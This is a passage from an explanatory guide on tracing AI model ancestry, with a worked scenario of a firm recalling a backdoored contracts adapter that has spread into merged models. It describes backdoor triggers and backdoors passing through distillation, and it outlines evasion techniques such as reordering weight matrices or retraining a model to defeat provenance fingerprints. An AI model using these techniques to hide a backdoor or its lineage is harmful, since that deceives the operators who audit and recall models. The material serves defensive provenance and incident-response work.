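Stemma uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model confidently gets wrong, giving an answer that unrelated models seldom give. A shared mistake is better evidence of common ancestry than a shared right answer, which any competent model may give. When the researchers sent plain text to every model, the older test did about as well as Stemma overall, but Stemma was still better at the strict threshold. A firm running an internal recall controls the engines and can send identical plain text to every model, which removes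 most of the older test's disadvantage.

A high match rate also does not show which of two models came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) infers the direction from training examples. A model fits its own training examples unusually well, and models trained from it inherit that fit, so the examples can show which model descended from which. The method rebuilds family trees from the probabilities that models assign to text, without using their weights, and was tested on 25 trees. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the training examples, because later examples leave a stronger trace than earlier ones. A firm that trains its own adapters could easily record that order for later use.

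### Comparing the weights directly

The firm has the weights of all its models, so it can compare them directly, which gives stronger evidence of shared origin than matching answers. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reconstructed model family trees from weights alone, and newer tools make the comparison much easier to run.

Merging adds *BA* to the base matrix *W*, so if the team subtracts *W* from the suspect model's matrix, what remains should be *BA*, apart from rounding. If someone merged two adapters at different strengths, the remainder is a mixture:

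*W′* − *W* ≈ *s₁B₁A₁* + *s₂B₂A₂*

The team knows both adapters, so it can calculate the strengths *s₁* and *s₂* that fit best. If the strength for the contracts adapter is near zero, the model probably does not contain it.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to merges of complete models. The subtraction is essential because models from the same base are more than 99% similar without it. For one merge, the publisher reported proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. The tool still did not label the model a merge, because the evidence fell below a threshold designed to prevent false accusations.

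The list of candidates has to be complete. In an experiment that left out a model's true parent, the fit gave 44% to a grandparent. The firm should therefore include the plain base model and every adapter it has ever approved.

If the team can't tell which base an unknown model came from, it can search a database of fingerprints. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, released in April 2026, compares five measurements of the weights and comes with fingerprints of about 150 base models. It misclassified 4 of 111 test pairs, all involving drastic changes such as cutting a model from 12 layers to 4 or rebuilding its vocabulary. Bin Adil and Aamir report no errors on 13 real derivatives and 107 unrelated pairs, an encouraging result from a small test.

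A similarity score is hard to interpret without scores from unrelated models for comparison. In 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Qwen.

Weight comparison has two limitations. Heavy compression can change weights by about as much as light training does, so the team should compare the uncompressed version if its maker still has it. Weight comparison also can't detect distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, because the two models share no weights. Chang and colleagues cite research in which specially built backdoors passed from the original model to the new one in this way. The firm can find distilled models only through its records or by comparing answers.

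Someone may also try to hide a model's ancestry. Reordering the rows and columns of its matrices can leave its answers unchanged while defeating a position-by-position comparison. Bin Adil and Aamir add a measurement that reordering does not affect, but they warn that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought robust. *SELF* (2025) reports results more favourable to the defender. Training a Llama 2 model to look unrelated to its original, or to resemble a Qwen model instead, removed much of its usefulness but barely changed its fingerprint.

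Disguise matters most when the firm doubts a vendor's account of a model. Colleagues who merged an adapter into a model to make it faster had no reason to hide it, so a search of the firm's own systems should work fairly well.

### Recalling the contracts adapter

The platform team removes the adapter from the promotion record, tells the gateway to refuse requests for it, and starts three searches.

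| Search | Running copies found | Machines | Merged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adapter's hashes in the load logs | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| The adapter's hash in other models' parent records | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight comparison of five models with incomplete parent records | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | 2 |

Eight of the nine copies are copies of the shared engine, and the ninth is a test engine that the contracts team left running in the evaluation zone. The merged model in the second row is a faster version that the contracts team requested, and the team had recorded its parents properly.

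A less careful recall would miss the model in the last row. The procurement team had merged the contracts adapter with its own, and the person who approved the result recorded only gpt-oss-120b as the parent. The weight comparison shows that the contracts adapter was merged at a strength of 0.6. Nobody knows whether the backdoor still works at that strength, and the team withdraws the model without testing this.

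A search for hashes alone would have found 9 of the 12 copies but missed three of the five machines. The gateway would have kept sending requests to both merged models, because neither has the adapter's name.

The number of credentials the team has to replace depends on the fault. The backdoor is in the weights, so it could act only through tools. The contracts adapter could use one credential, which gives the plug-in read access to the contracts folder. The procurement model could also use the credentials for a mailbox and a supplier database. The team suspends all three, checks the logs to see what the tools did with them, and issues new ones.

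If the publisher had hidden working code in the files instead, the count would be much higher. Suppose each of the four production machines holds five credentials, two of which are the same on every machine. That makes 4 × 3 + 2 = 14 different credentials, and the tools' three bring the total to 17. The test engine adds none because the firm gave it no credentials.

Restoring the service is fairly simple. The team copies the logs and the adapter's files to the locked folder, deletes the stored prompt results the adapter produced, and restarts the eight engines one at a time so that the other teams can keep working. The contracts and procurement teams go back to the plain base model, which does their work less well but has no known fault.

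The restart does not correct summaries that lawyers have already used. The gateway's log lists 2,400 summaries from the contracts adapter, and six of the summarised contracts name the supplier that triggers the backdoor. Lawyers reread those six contracts immediately. The publisher may have planted other triggers, so the team also has the base model summarise all 2,400 contracts again, and the lawyers check those where the two summaries differ on liability, price or termination. The team should check the procurement model's output the same way, starting with any emails it sent without review.

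The firm can rehearse tracing and withdrawing a component with a harmless adapter. Someone outside the platform team merges the adapter into a test copy of the base model, leaves the parent field incomplete and deploys the result on a spare machine. The platform team then has an afternoon to find every copy. If it finds only the copies recorded in the load logs, the firm should fix its parent records before it approves another merged model.
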